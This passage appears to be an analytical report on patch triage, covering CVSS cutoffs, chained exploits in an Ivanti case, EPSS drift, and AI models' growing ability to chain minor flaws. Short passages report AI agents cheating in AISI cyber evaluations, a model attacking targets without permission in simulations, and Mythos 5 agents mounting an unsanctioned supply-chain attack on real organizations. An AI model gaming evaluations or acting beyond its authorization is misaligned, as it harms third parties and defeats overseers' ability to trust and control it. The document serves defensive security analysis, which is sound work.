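If all three premises are true, a severity queue protects an organization from every chain with at least one high-scoring link, and the low-scoring links can be fixed later.

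The Ivanti case largely supports this argument. A cutoff at 7.0 would have selected CVE-2026-104935, which scores 8.6, and CVE-2026-111357 under either of its scores. It would have skipped the file flaw, but that wouldn't have mattered, because an outsider without an account could no longer get in. For the 16 days between the two sets of patches, only the repair of the entry flaw protected customers who had installed the October 13 update from this chain. Because coverage counts exploited flaws separately, the cutoff's coverage would be two out of three, even though it would have broken the whole chain.

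The cutoff is also more likely to catch at least one link as a chain gets longer. About half of this year's CVEs score 7.0 or more, so if the links in a chain were a random selection of CVEs, 75% of two-link chains and 87.5% of three-link chains would have at least one link at or above the cutoff.

But few teams can fix half of all flaws promptly. A team that fixes only the top 5% would fix at least one link in 14% of random three-link chains. It would reach its limit among the flaws scoring 9.8, before getting to any of the Ivanti flaws, which all score lower. Attackers also don't choose links at random. Low-scoring flaws tend to stay unpatched for longer, which makes them more useful to an attacker who needs a link that will still work in six months.

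An attacker doesn't always need every link in a chain, because some links only make an attack worse. According to Alum, CVE-2026-104935 let a stranger run commands on the Ivanti device. Fixing only CVE-2026-111357 would have denied the intruder complete control, but they could still have got in. It therefore matters which link a team fixes, but the scores don't show where a flaw comes in a chain.

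#### When every link scores low

A severity queue doesn't help if every flaw in a chain scores below the cutoff. In the variation on FIRST's example, flaws scoring 5.5 and 6.3 form a chain scoring 7.6. The team would fix neither flaw until it had dealt with everything above the cutoff, which may never happen.

#### When the high-scoring link is a zero-day

On October 3, Ivanti's customers had no patch to install and no score to rank. Kovacs (2026), in *Ivanti Patches Two More Zero-Days Exploited in Connect Secure Attack Chain*, classes the two later flaws as zero-days too, so no triage rule could have stopped the first attacks. Patching later doesn't undo the theft of credentials, so FORSMILE tells customers to update, look for signs of intrusion, and replace credentials that may have leaked.

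A chain that mixes unknown and known flaws is more of a problem for a severity cutoff. Suppose an attacker combines a zero-day that would score 9 with a two-year-old flaw that scores 4.3 and has a patch. Defenders can't fix the zero-day in advance, so patching the old flaw is the only way to break the chain before the attack, but a severity cutoff would leave that flaw open because of its low score.

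#### When attackers can reuse a low-scoring link

A flaw that turns limited access into complete control can follow any flaw that gives limited access. Suppose five entry flaws in a product each score 8.0, and an attacker could follow any of them with the same internal flaw, which scores 5.0. A team that fixes the highest scores first has to make five repairs to break the five chains, while fixing the internal flaw would break them all. The entry flaws would still need fixing because of the harm each does alone. But if the team fixes only those five, a sixth entry flaw next month will give an attacker the whole chain again.

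New entry flaws are a realistic worry with Ivanti. When CyberScoop reported on the phone-management flaws, it counted 31 Ivanti flaws that CISA had added to KEV since late 2021. An organization that installed only the October 13 update would have left two flaws that an attacker could chain with a new entry flaw. It isn't clear whether someone with a stolen account could have used those two flaws without CVE-2026-104935. But according to published descriptions, both require an authenticated user, and UTA0576 was collecting passwords, so relying on that update alone for long would have been unwise.

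### How often the argument fails

Nobody seems to have published how many chains have only low-scoring links, how many depend on a zero-day, or how many share links with other chains. Public records make counting hard. A KEV entry has fields for the product, the type of weakness, the dates, the required action and any known ransomware use, but none for other flaws that attackers used with the listed one. CISA can mention a combination only in the text, as it did for the two later Ivanti flaws.

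By Beardsley's count, over 80% of the entries in the KEV catalog are rated High or Critical, about 16% are Medium and less than 1% are Low. A chain made entirely of flaws below the cutoff would have to come from the last two groups, which make up about one-sixth of the catalog, or roughly 250 flaws. This suggests, indirectly, that such chains are a minority of the ones CISA knows about.

However, KEV probably undercounts low-scoring flaws used in chains. UTA0576 deleted logs that would have shown how it got in, and Volexity had to reconstruct the attack from copies of the device's memory and disk. An investigator with less evidence might identify the entry flaw and miss the others.

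Beardsley also lists the 16 KEV entries that had a deadline of less than a week. Nine of them arrived in three batches, each made up of flaws from one vendor that CISA added on the same day:

| Vendor and date | Critical | High | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper, November 2023 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Microsoft, July 2025 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cisco, September 2025 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All six Medium flaws among the 16 entries are in these batches, each alongside a flaw with a higher rating. Beardsley doesn't say that attackers chained them, but chaining would explain why CISA wanted flaws with middling scores repaired so quickly. If the batches were chains, each included a flaw that a severity cutoff would have selected, as in the Ivanti case. But three batches are a very small sample, and they come from the most urgent cases, which are likely to involve a severe flaw. The ratings are also the ones on record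 in January 2026. Defenders may have seen lower scores at the time, because analysts sometimes raise a score once attackers have shown what a flaw can do.

There is even less evidence about reuse. Measuring it would require records of which flaws attackers used together in each of many incidents. KEV and the data behind EPSS record exploitation one flaw at a time.

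## What AI systems have been shown to do with minor flaws

In the Ivanti attack, a hacking group chained a flaw that scored 4.3 with two flaws that scored much higher. AI systems can now chain flaws too. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that is unusually good at breaking into software. The company gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available.

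Most of the public evidence about AI chaining flaws concerns this one model. That evidence shows convincingly that AI can chain flaws, but there is much less evidence that the flaws were minor enough for a severity cutoff to have left them for later. There seems to be no documented attack on a real target in which an AI system chained minor flaws.

### Anthropic's demonstrations

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that their main concern in Anthropic's internal testing was that Mythos Preview could combine partial exploits into complete attacks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, a web browser exploit in which the model chained four vulnerabilities to escape both of the barriers that normally confine a web page.

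Carlini and colleagues give no severity rating for any of these four flaws and don't name the browser, because none of their browser exploits had a patch yet. Some later accounts call the flaws low-severity, but at least one may well have been severe. The CVSS 3.1 formula gives 8.8 to a browser flaw that lets a malicious page run its own code once someone visits it, if the worst case is full control.

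For several browsers, the model found the flaws and built a first exploit by itself, and the researchers then worked with it to make the exploit more severe. In one case, the finished chain let a web page write to the kernel of a visitor's operating system. Carlini and colleagues don't make clear whether this was the four-flaw exploit.

Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview chained two, three or sometimes four flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Anthropic does not call these flaws minor outright, but it explains that a single kernel flaw often permits only one forbidden action, such as reading protected memory or writing to it, and that neither is very useful alone when all the defenses are on.

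A flaw that has little use alone doesn't necessarily have a low score. A flaw that only lets an ordinary user read all the protected data on a machine scores 5.5, as in the variation on FIRST's example. One that only lets the user alter that data also scores 5.5, or 7.8 if the analyst assumes this leads to complete control. The same two-flaw chain could therefore have one flaw above a cutoff of 7.0 or none, depending on who scored the flaws.

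Mythos Preview found Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but the kernel's layered defenses kept it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans. Its successful Linux chains all started from an account on the target machine. It also found a flaw in software that runs virtual machines, which could conceivably serve as a link in a chain, but it couldn't build a working exploit for it.

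#### Known flaws with patches

One of Anthropic's experiments resembles a triage team's situation because it used published flaws that already had patches. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 Linux kernel flaws reported in 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to use each to give an ordinary user complete control of the system, adding other flaws where one wasn't enough. More than half of the attempts succeeded, with no human help after the first instruction.

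Carlini and colleagues describe two of the successes. One required the model to chain several exploits, and the whole job took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The other began with a flaw that an automated testing tool had reported as an illegal memory read, though it also allowed illegal writes. A triage team that relied on the tool's report would have underrated the flaw.

Carlini and colleagues don't give the flaws' CVSS scores or say how many of the successes used a chain, which are the figures that would matter most here. Both exploits they describe need a non-default setting that most hardened machines disable. They report that in a few cases, when they asked the model to exploit known kernel flaws, it referred to other people's published walkthroughs. They doubt that this explains the results, since the model wrote exploits of similar sophistication for previously unknown flaws.

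#### The Firefox figures

In the Firefox test behind Anthropic's most quoted number, Mythos Preview turned flaws in the browser into working exploits 181 times, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, did so twice in several hundred attempts. The test left out the browser's sandbox and other protections. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a critical blog post by flyingpenguin, calculates that the 181 successes came from 250 runs, a rate of 72.4%. It also cites a figure in Anthropic's technical documentation in which the rate falls to 4.4% without the two most exploitable bugs.

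The criticism is fair, because the 72.4% mostly measures how reliably the model can use two very good flaws, which is a poor guide to what it can do with mediocre ones. But 4.4% is still several times the older model's rate, and the evidence from the Linux chains doesn't depend on the Firefox test.

Carlini and colleagues expect models to weaken defenses that work mainly by making an attack tedious, because a model can get through tedious steps quickly. Mythos Preview wrote some exploits in hours that expert testers said would have taken them weeks. The same concern applies to triage, where leaving minor flaws unpatched has been tolerable partly because chaining them took a skilled person's time and there was usually an easier way in.

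Anthropic reports flaws in order of severity. The model rates each one, and human reviewers check the highest-rated before Anthropic tells the software's maintainers. The ratings appear sound for single flaws, since reviewers agreed exactly with the model on 89% of 198 reports and were within one level on 98%. But this order leaves the low-rated findings until last, even though they might be links in chains.

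### What the first users reported

The most direct public statement about minor flaws comes from Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of millions of internet applications. The company tested the AI model Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories and published its impressions on May 18 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare reports that Mythos Preview combined low-severity bugs that would usually "sit invisible in a backlog" into a single, more severe exploit. It also reports that other leading models found a fair number of the same bugs and sometimes reasoned about them better than expected, but they would explain why an interesting bug mattered and then stop, without finishing the chain or settling whether anyone could exploit the bug.

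Cloudflare's evidence is better than Anthropic's on one point, because Cloudflare explicitly calls the chained flaws low-severity and didn't build the model. Its main weakness is that Cloudflare didn't publish how many chains the model completed, how many flaws each one had, or how often an attempt failed. Cloudflare also chose not to benchmark Mythos Preview against the earlier models because it considered the new model a different kind of tool, so the comparison rests on its engineers' judgment.

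Cloudflare presumably assigned the "low-severity" rating itself, since it was examining its own code and bugs that a company finds and fixes internally often never get a CVE. The rating therefore does not necessarily mean a low CVSS score. The model also had the source code, which an attacker would have for open-source software but usually not for a company's internal systems. The test therefore shows what a defender with full access could do with one company's software. An attacker facing a typical network would have to combine flaws in products from many vendors, often without the source code.

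Palo Alto Networks, a security company, told Axios that it had found 75 bugs with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with the 5 to 10 it usually finds in a month. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), the company's researchers say the models are increasingly capable of linking "seemingly low-severity vulnerabilities into workable attack chains." Palo Alto Networks gave no count of chains either, but its account suggests that the ability isn't unique to Mythos Preview. Both companies sell protection against attacks, so they have some interest in making the threat sound serious, though each also admitted to flaws in its own products.

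When a model completes a chain, defenders can also see which minor flaws matter. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that both companies found this helpful in deciding which low-severity flaws to fix.

The same review includes a much weaker result for curl, a widely used data-transfer program and one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world. Its maintainers had already run several AI scanners over the code. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four others that weren't real. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did notably better than the earlier tools. Chaining requires at least two flaws, so even a very capable model has little to work with in a codebase that has hardly any left.

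### Outside evaluations

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build exploits, into a single index. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a real jump in exploitation ability.

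It is unclear whether newer models are better at finding flaws, because there was no suitable benchmark. Companies in Project Glasswing reported a far larger number of serious flaws after April, but the project also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models could recognize several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased.

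This fits Cloudflare's experience. Earlier models and ordinary scanners could already find many minor flaws, and organizations had long lists of them. In 2026, models got better at using them. That is a problem for severity cutoffs, which rely on low-scoring flaws being of little use to attackers, even if attackers know about them.

But the index doesn't directly measure the ability to combine minor flaws. Several of the benchmarks give the model a known flaw that is already serious. One uses 41 vulnerabilities in a browser component, all known or strongly suspected to let an attacker run code. A high score on such a test shows skill at exploiting serious flaws, but whether that skill carries over to combining minor ones has to be inferred.

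#### Simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run tests that are closer to a chain. The main one in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", focuses on industrial equipment.

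AISI first tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5.

| Simulation | Early Mythos Preview | Newer Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
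|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | None | 3 of 10 | None |

The table shows complete takeovers. With ten attempts per model, the difference between 3 and 6 could easily be due to chance, but no earlier model had completed either simulation.

The simulations were easier than a real attack because the model started with network access, faced no defenders or defensive tools, and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network, but that its performance against well-defended systems was still unknown.

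The people who built the simulations also made sure that a path to takeover existed. A real network may have no such path, and a model could use up its whole budget looking for one. Some of the 32 steps, such as reconnaissance, don't exploit any vulnerability, and AISI doesn't describe the flaws that are exploited as minor. The results are therefore strong evidence that a model can keep a long attack going, but only indirect evidence about chaining low-scoring flaws.

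Some of a model's successes in these tests may come from cheating. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is a reason for caution about the exact success rates.

#### Newer models

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, a newer model of the same kind as Mythos Preview, which the company says is only modestly better at cybersecurity tasks. In results Epoch AI collected from a benchmark by the security company Irregular, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Mythos 5 in 36.7%. A run counts as a success only if the model finishes the entire attack scenario.

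Some of AISI's later work studies a different problem, whether models attack things they have no permission to attack. In September, for example, it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this in simulations more often than the company's previous models. Nobody seems to have repeated Cloudflare's comparison on the newer models and published the counts, so the public evidence on minor flaws is several months older than the best models and probably understates what they can do.

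### Does a low score mean a flaw is hard to exploit?

One study has compared AI exploitation with the scores directly. Shaikh (2026), in *FORGE*, had AI agents try to exploit 603 CVEs, one at a time, in simplified test applications. The agents managed at least to trigger the flaw in 409 cases, or 67.8%. The rate barely changed with the flaw's EPSS score:

| EPSS score | Share of flaws exploited |
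|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 68.6% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 68.0% |
| 1% to 10% | 67.7% |
| 10% or more | 62.5% |

The results for CVSS showed no clear trend either. Shaikh also graded how far each attack got, from no effect to full compromise, and calculated the rank correlation between these grades and each score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was 0.06 for EPSS and 0.02 for CVSS, neither statistically distinguishable from 0.

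Most of the flatness across CVSS and EPSS scores comes from how the test worked, so it doesn't prove that the scores are useless against an AI attacker. The system failed to produce a working test application for 179 of the 603 flaws. The agents triggered 409 of the other 424, or 96.5%, and when nearly every flaw is exploitable, no score can separate the exploitable ones from the rest. The overall 68% success rate mainly reflects how often the system could set up a test, and there is no reason to expect CVSS or EPSS to predict that.

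The test applications also had none of the protections of real ones, such as login checks and filters. CVSS lowers a flaw's score when an attacker needs an account or unusual conditions, so the tests removed some of the obstacles that a low score reflects. EPSS forecasts which flaws attackers will choose to exploit, and attackers ignore thousands that they could exploit. Shaikh acknowledges that the results show what is possible under favorable conditions, not the risk to a particular organization. Shaikh also acknowledges that they come from a single collection of 2024 and 2025 flaws in open-source web software and libraries.

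Of the flaws that the agents exploited in Shaikh's study, 389 had an EPSS score below 10%, and these were no harder for them than the 32 that scored higher. A low EPSS score is therefore a poor guide to how hard a flaw would be for a capable AI system to exploit. If many flaws have been safe only because attackers didn't bother with them, the scores could become less accurate once exploiting them takes less effort. Shaikh tested each flaw separately, so the study has no results on chaining them.

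### Attacks on real targets

In the published cases closest to an AI system chaining low-severity flaws in a real attack, either there was only one flaw, the flaws weren't known to be minor, or AI wasn't known to have chained them.

Google's threat analysts described the closest case in November, in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one AI framework exploited flaws without human input. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) adds that attackers are using teams of AI agents to speed up multi-stage intrusions.

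The flaws already had patches, so good triage could have made a difference. But neither summary gives the flaws' severity or describes them as a chain, and an intrusion can have several stages without chaining flaws.

In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit used a single flaw to get around two-factor authentication in a popular system administration tool. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the group planned to use it on a large scale but made errors that probably hindered them. Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attack (*Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*). To use a flaw of this kind, an attacker would normally first need the password, which could be stolen.

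Other cases involved AI agents but apparently no chain of software flaws. ITPro reports in *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that attackers used agents to break into a cloud system and then plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials, all in under six hours. In another case, which Google described, the intruder found an exposed access token, which works like a password, according to SecurityBrief US.

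During a routine AISI cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, AI agents took what AISI calls sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, which no one had told them to do. AISI later identified the model as Mythos 5 and the action as a supply-chain attack, an attempt to reach targets through the software or services they depend on. AISI doesn't mention a chain of minor flaws in its summaries.

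The Ivanti attack was a real chain that included a low-scoring flaw, but that isn't evidence of automation, since people were chaining flaws long before AI could. Google found in its review of zero-days exploited in 2025 that better defenses on phones had pushed some attackers to chain more vulnerabilities to get the access they wanted.

#### From demonstration to attack

An AI model has chained low-severity flaws in a company's own software, and attackers' AI agents have exploited patched flaws without human help. Both are documented. Attackers may already be using AI agents to chain minor flaws, but this is an inference. Google treats it as a possibility to prepare for, and advises companies to use AI scanning tools to find weaknesses that look minor separately but could form a chain.

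The inference depends partly on whether attackers can get a good enough model. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, and Cloudflare found that the model sometimes refused security work on its own, but too inconsistently to be a safeguard. Open-weight models are a more lasting concern because anyone can download them and run them without the developer's supervision. In July, AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

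If the same delay applied to Mythos Preview, a downloadable equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI warns against that calculation because it measured the delay before open models had a chance to match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Also in July, AISI and its US counterpart found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading American closed models.

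The lack of a documented case is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If the logs survive, investigators can usually see which flaws an attacker used, but not whether a person or an AI chose them. Google could say only that it believed AI had helped with the exploit in May, even though that exploit used a single flaw and its analysts had the code. An investigator who found two minor flaws and a major one on a compromised machine would have even less evidence of AI involvement.

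## Whether a model trained on past attackers can anticipate automated ones

EPSS forecasts exploitation by learning from past attacks. If AI makes it worthwhile to exploit flaws that human attackers used to ignore, past attacks will predict future ones less well, and EPSS will score those flaws too low. How accurate its forecasts remain depends on what changes and on whether anyone records it.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

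A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the cases it later judges. In a hypothetical year with 10,000 new CVEs, exploit code is public for 1,000, and attackers exploit 10% of those and 0.1% of the other 9,000. A model that has learned these rates ranks the 1,000 first, and a team that fixes only those covers 100 of the 109 exploited flaws.

*Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) classifies shifts by what changes and what stays fixed. In the notation below, X is a flaw's features, y is whether attackers exploit it, and P is probability.

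- In a covariate shift, the mix of flaws, P(X), changes, but flaws with given features are as likely to be exploited as before. For example, people searching code with AI might add 10,000 CVEs that have no public exploit code. Every score is still right.
- In a prior-probability shift, the base rate, P(y), changes, but the exploited flaws look the same as before. For example, new criminal groups might start up and exploit twice as many flaws of both kinds. The ranking is still right, but the scores are about half what they should be.
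- In a concept shift, the link between features and exploitation, P(y|X), changes. For example, attackers might find a use for flaws without public exploit code and exploit 1% of them instead of 0.1%. The scores for those flaws are now ten times too low.

The table shows what happens if the team goes on fixing only the flaws with public exploit code.

| Change | Exploited flaws | Coverage | Efficiency |
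|---|---|---|---|
| None | 109 | 92% | 10% |
| 10,000 more CVEs without exploit code | 119 | 84% | 10% |
| Twice as much exploitation of both kinds | 218 | 92% | 20% |
| Ten times as much exploitation of flaws without exploit code | 190 | 53% | 10% |

The concept shift does by far the most harm, yet efficiency stays at 10%, so a team that checked only how many of its urgent repairs had been worth making would not notice the harm. Concept shift is also the hardest to correct, because the model has to learn new patterns, whereas after a change in the base rate the developers can rescale the scores.

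Real changes often mix these kinds, and the terms vary. *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on malware detection, uses "concept drift" for any such shift and gives the constant evolution of malware as the main cause.

### Which kind automated chaining would cause

Using AI to find flaws changes the mix of CVEs, whereas using it to chain them would mainly cause a concept shift. Attackers have had little use for a flaw that requires an account, does limited damage and has no public exploit code, so a model trained on their behavior gives it a low score. If software can combine that flaw with others with little effort, the same features go with a higher chance of exploitation. There is still no public case of an AI system chaining minor flaws against a real target.

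Retraining could correct only part of the error. Suppose a product has 100 minor flaws with similar features, and attackers can chain two of them with a more serious flaw. After retraining, the model might give all 100 a score of 2%. Those scores would be perfectly calibrated, but the team still wouldn't know which two to fix, because the features of each flaw don't show how it combines with others.

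A model could account for relationships between flaws. The closest example in *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (Alam, 2026), a review of research on prioritization, is a graph that Yu and colleagues built with more than 355,000 nodes and four million links to predict which vulnerabilities attackers will exploit together. Alam points out that the graph doesn't show whether an attacker on a particular network could get from one flaw to the next. A model of this kind also needs examples of flaws that attackers have used together, and KEV has no field for them.

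### Attacks that leave no label

A model like EPSS learns from labels that record whether each flaw was exploited. If an attack goes unnoticed, the flaw is labeled "not exploited", and the model learns to rate similar flaws as unlikely to be exploited. This error can occur even if attackers never change their habits, and it is hard to detect because the test data usually have the same gaps as the training data.

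Suciu, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Exploitability*, measured how wrong labels affect a related forecast, which is whether someone will develop a working exploit for a flaw. It doesn't cover whether attackers will use the exploit. Some wrong labels occur across all kinds of flaws, because any exploit may be secret or not yet written. Others are concentrated in particular kinds. For instance, Symantec's attack records would contain no Linux exploits because the company had no product for Linux. Suciu and colleagues tested 12 sources of exploit evidence for bias on eight features (six common types of weakness and two operating systems, Windows and Linux). Every source was biased on at least four.

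They then deliberately corrupted the training data, one feature at a time. They labeled every flaw with that feature as unexploited, trained the model, and tested it against the original labels. With uncorrupted training data, the model had an efficiency of 83% at 80% coverage. For six of the eight features, the corruption lowered efficiency only slightly, to between 78% and 81%, probably because other features carried much of the same information. But efficiency fell to 58% when the mislabeled flaws were cross-site scripting and to 61% when they were SQL injection, two common weaknesses in web applications.

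A modified training method brought those two figures back up to 75% and 81%. It reduces the penalty for giving a high score to a flaw whose "not exploited" label is suspect. To use it, someone has to know which kind of flaw has unreliable labels and correctly label a small sample (at most 51 flaws in these experiments).

When attackers chain flaws, defenders can guess which labels are unreliable. Flaws that an intruder uses after getting in are less visible to sensors at the edge of a network, and the group that attacked Ivanti devices deleted logs that would have shown its method. But nobody seems to have a correctly labeled sample of such flaws. Retraining EPSS more often wouldn't help, because the new labels would be unreliable in the same way.

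### What a fall in efficiency means

If the efficiency of a team's EPSS list halves, the model may have got worse, or there may be more CVEs that nobody exploits. The first row of the table gives Martinuz and Ceravolo's result for the top 5% of 2025 flaws by EPSS, and the other two rows are hypothetical.

| | CVEs | Places on the 5% list | Later KEV entries | Caught | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
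| 2025 result | 38,368 | 1,919 | 40 | 16 | 0.83% | 40% |
| CVEs double, exploited flaws don't | 76,736 | 3,837 | 40 | 16 | 0.42% | 40% |
| The model gets worse | 38,368 | 1,919 | 40 | 8 | 0.42% | 20% |

Efficiency is the same in both hypothetical cases, but coverage differs. If the number of CVEs doubles, the model ranks flaws as well as before and its list is still eight times better than a random one, whereas if the model gets worse, its list is only four times better.

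The comparison works only if the list contains the same share of all CVEs each time. A team that can't double its work could still list only 1,919 CVEs, or 2.5% of the larger total. Going by the 2025 results, a list of that length would catch between 8 and 16 of the 40. The team's coverage would fall even though the model's predictions were no worse.

In Martinuz and Ceravolo's data, EPSS's efficiency halved to 0.40% in the first quarter of 2026. About half of the decline came from a fall in the base rate, the share of flaws that later entered KEV, from 0.10% to 0.07%. The rest came from a fall in coverage from 40% to 27%. But only 11 of the quarter's flaws later entered KEV, which is too few to establish either part of the decline.

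### Tests that respect dates

A test can overstate a model's forecasting ability if the training data includes attacks later than the ones the model must predict. For example, if researchers train a model on a random 80% of the CVEs from 2020 to 2025 and test it on the rest, it will have learned from attacks in 2025 before it predicts exploitation in 2021. A fair test trains the model on earlier flaws and tests it on later ones, using only information that was public at the time of prediction.

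Suciu and colleagues tested their model this way on flaws disclosed between January 2010 and March 2020. One month after disclosure, at 60% coverage, its efficiency was 86%. The next best method, which relied on Twitter posts, reached 49%, and an early version of EPSS that they retrained for the task also did worse than their model. These efficiencies look high compared with those for real attacks because working exploits are much more common than recorded exploitation. About 31% of the flaws in their full collection had a working exploit, so a random list would have had an efficiency of about 31%.

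The best evidence for predicting exploits came from published demonstration code. Simpler code suggested that a working exploit would be easier to write. A model trained only on features of this code reached 93% efficiency while covering half of the exploited flaws that had demonstration code. But this pattern reflects how much effort human exploit writers were willing to spend. If an AI system can work through complex code with little effort, complexity will no longer be a good sign that a flaw is hard to exploit, which would be a concept shift in the model's most useful information.

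Suciu and colleagues also gave up recent training data to get more reliable labels. They left out the past year's flaws because evidence of an exploit can take that long to appear, and they found that they had to retrain the model every six months to maintain its performance. The newest flaws in the training data were therefore always 12 to 18 months old. On that schedule, a change in attackers' methods in April 2026 would not enter the training data until April 2027 at the earliest. EPSS can learn sooner because its labels come from daily sensor activity, but it risks treating flaws as unexploited when the evidence hasn't arrived yet.

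#### Language models as forecasters

Several groups have tried using language models to predict exploitation from the text of a CVE record, which is available from the first day. Iannone and colleagues tested 72 combinations of methods and data along with five pretrained language models. According to Alam, CVE descriptions and SecurityFocus mailing list discussions were the most useful sources when testing followed chronological order. The language models did poorly without additional training on security text.

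Later work hasn't settled the question. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies, only four of which dealt with exploitability. It describes the results for exploit prediction as "competitive but not decisive" against EPSS, and finds that the reported advantages of language models aren't stable over time. Many of the studies split their data randomly, and only seven published their code, data or prompts.

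Unlike EPSS, a language model may have been trained on news about the attack it is asked to predict, in which case it is recalling the attack rather than forecasting it. Researchers can guard against this by testing only flaws published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Surprisingly, Haddad and colleagues found that performance could be better on those later flaws, as Ullah and colleagues report. This suggests that the flaws differed between the periods, so even with this precaution, a higher score can reflect easier flaws rather than better forecasting.

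Empirical Security's *Benchmarking LLMs on the Vulnerability Prioritization Task* compared EPSS with GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5. None of the three language models reached 70% efficiency at any level of coverage, and their efficiency dropped sharply beyond about 15% coverage. The company thinks they had run out of public information about known exploitation by then. Empirical Security sells a competing kind of model. The language models it tested are also several generations old, so the result doesn't show how well current ones would do.

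### What changed in 2026

The mix of flaws has clearly changed. Microsoft's October release fixed 1,407 CVEs, more than the 1,261 it fixed in all of 2020, its previous record year. *CISA warns of new Ivanti bug being exploited* (Greig, 2026) reports that the previous monthly record was September's 973 and that the total for 2026 had already passed 4,000. It isn't clear how much of the increase is due to AI. According to Recorded Future's *AI Hype vs. Reality*, Microsoft said its April release, then the second largest on record, did not reflect a significant increase in AI discoveries, but that was six months before the October release.

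Anthropic's own search for flaws gives a better idea of what AI can add. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the vulnerabilities that its Claude models have found in open-source software. On November 2, it showed these totals:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
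| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |
| CVE records issued | 230 |

Anthropic reported 3,225 of the 5,087 directly to maintainers without an outside review, so the stages don't form a strict sequence, and some of those reports may be false alarms. The firms and Anthropic report critical and high-severity flaws first. Human review is the bottleneck, so some confirmed flaws have not reached the maintainers yet.

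The 230 CVE records are only about 0.2% of this year's total, so this program explains almost none of the surge so far. Only 12% of the reported flaws are known to have a patch, and EPSS can't score those that have no CVE. Many of these may enter the catalog over the next year, which could make the program's effect larger. They won't all be severe. Nearly half of the CVEs that Anthropic has listed publicly are rated Medium or Low, even though the program gives priority to more severe flaws.

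Sources differ on whether the base rate of exploitation has changed. VulnCheck's share of exploited CVEs has stayed at about 1.4%, which would mean that exploitation has grown as fast as the number of CVEs. CISA's additions to KEV were up by only about 45% by late November, while the number of CVEs more than doubled. KEV's slower growth could reflect a change in attackers' behavior or a limit on how many cases CISA can confirm, and these figures can't show which.

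#### Time from disclosure to exploitation

Martinuz and Ceravolo's counts also show how soon flaws entered KEV after the NVD published them, though they didn't present the data this way.

| Days from NVD publication to KEV listing | Published March 17 to December 31, 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 70 (53%) | 27 (61%) |
| 8 to 30 | 22 (17%) | 6 (14%) |
| 31 to 210 | 40 (30%) | 11 (25%) |
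| Total | 132 | 44 |

The early 2026 flaws entered KEV somewhat sooner, but there are only 44 of them, so the difference of eight percentage points could easily be due to chance. Both groups also predate most of this year's surge. A KEV listing can come after the first attack, as it did by ten days for the Ivanti entry flaw.

Even without a trend, the table poses a problem for forecasting, because more than half of the flaws that CISA listed were already in KEV after a week. Any model that relies on public information has to wait for that information to appear. Suciu and colleagues found that their model, which predicted something different from KEV listings, needed about ten days of published write-ups and demonstration code to approach its best performance. On the day of disclosure, it scored the average unexploited flaw above 44% of the exploited ones, and ten days later above only 14%.

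### Whether EPSS can keep up

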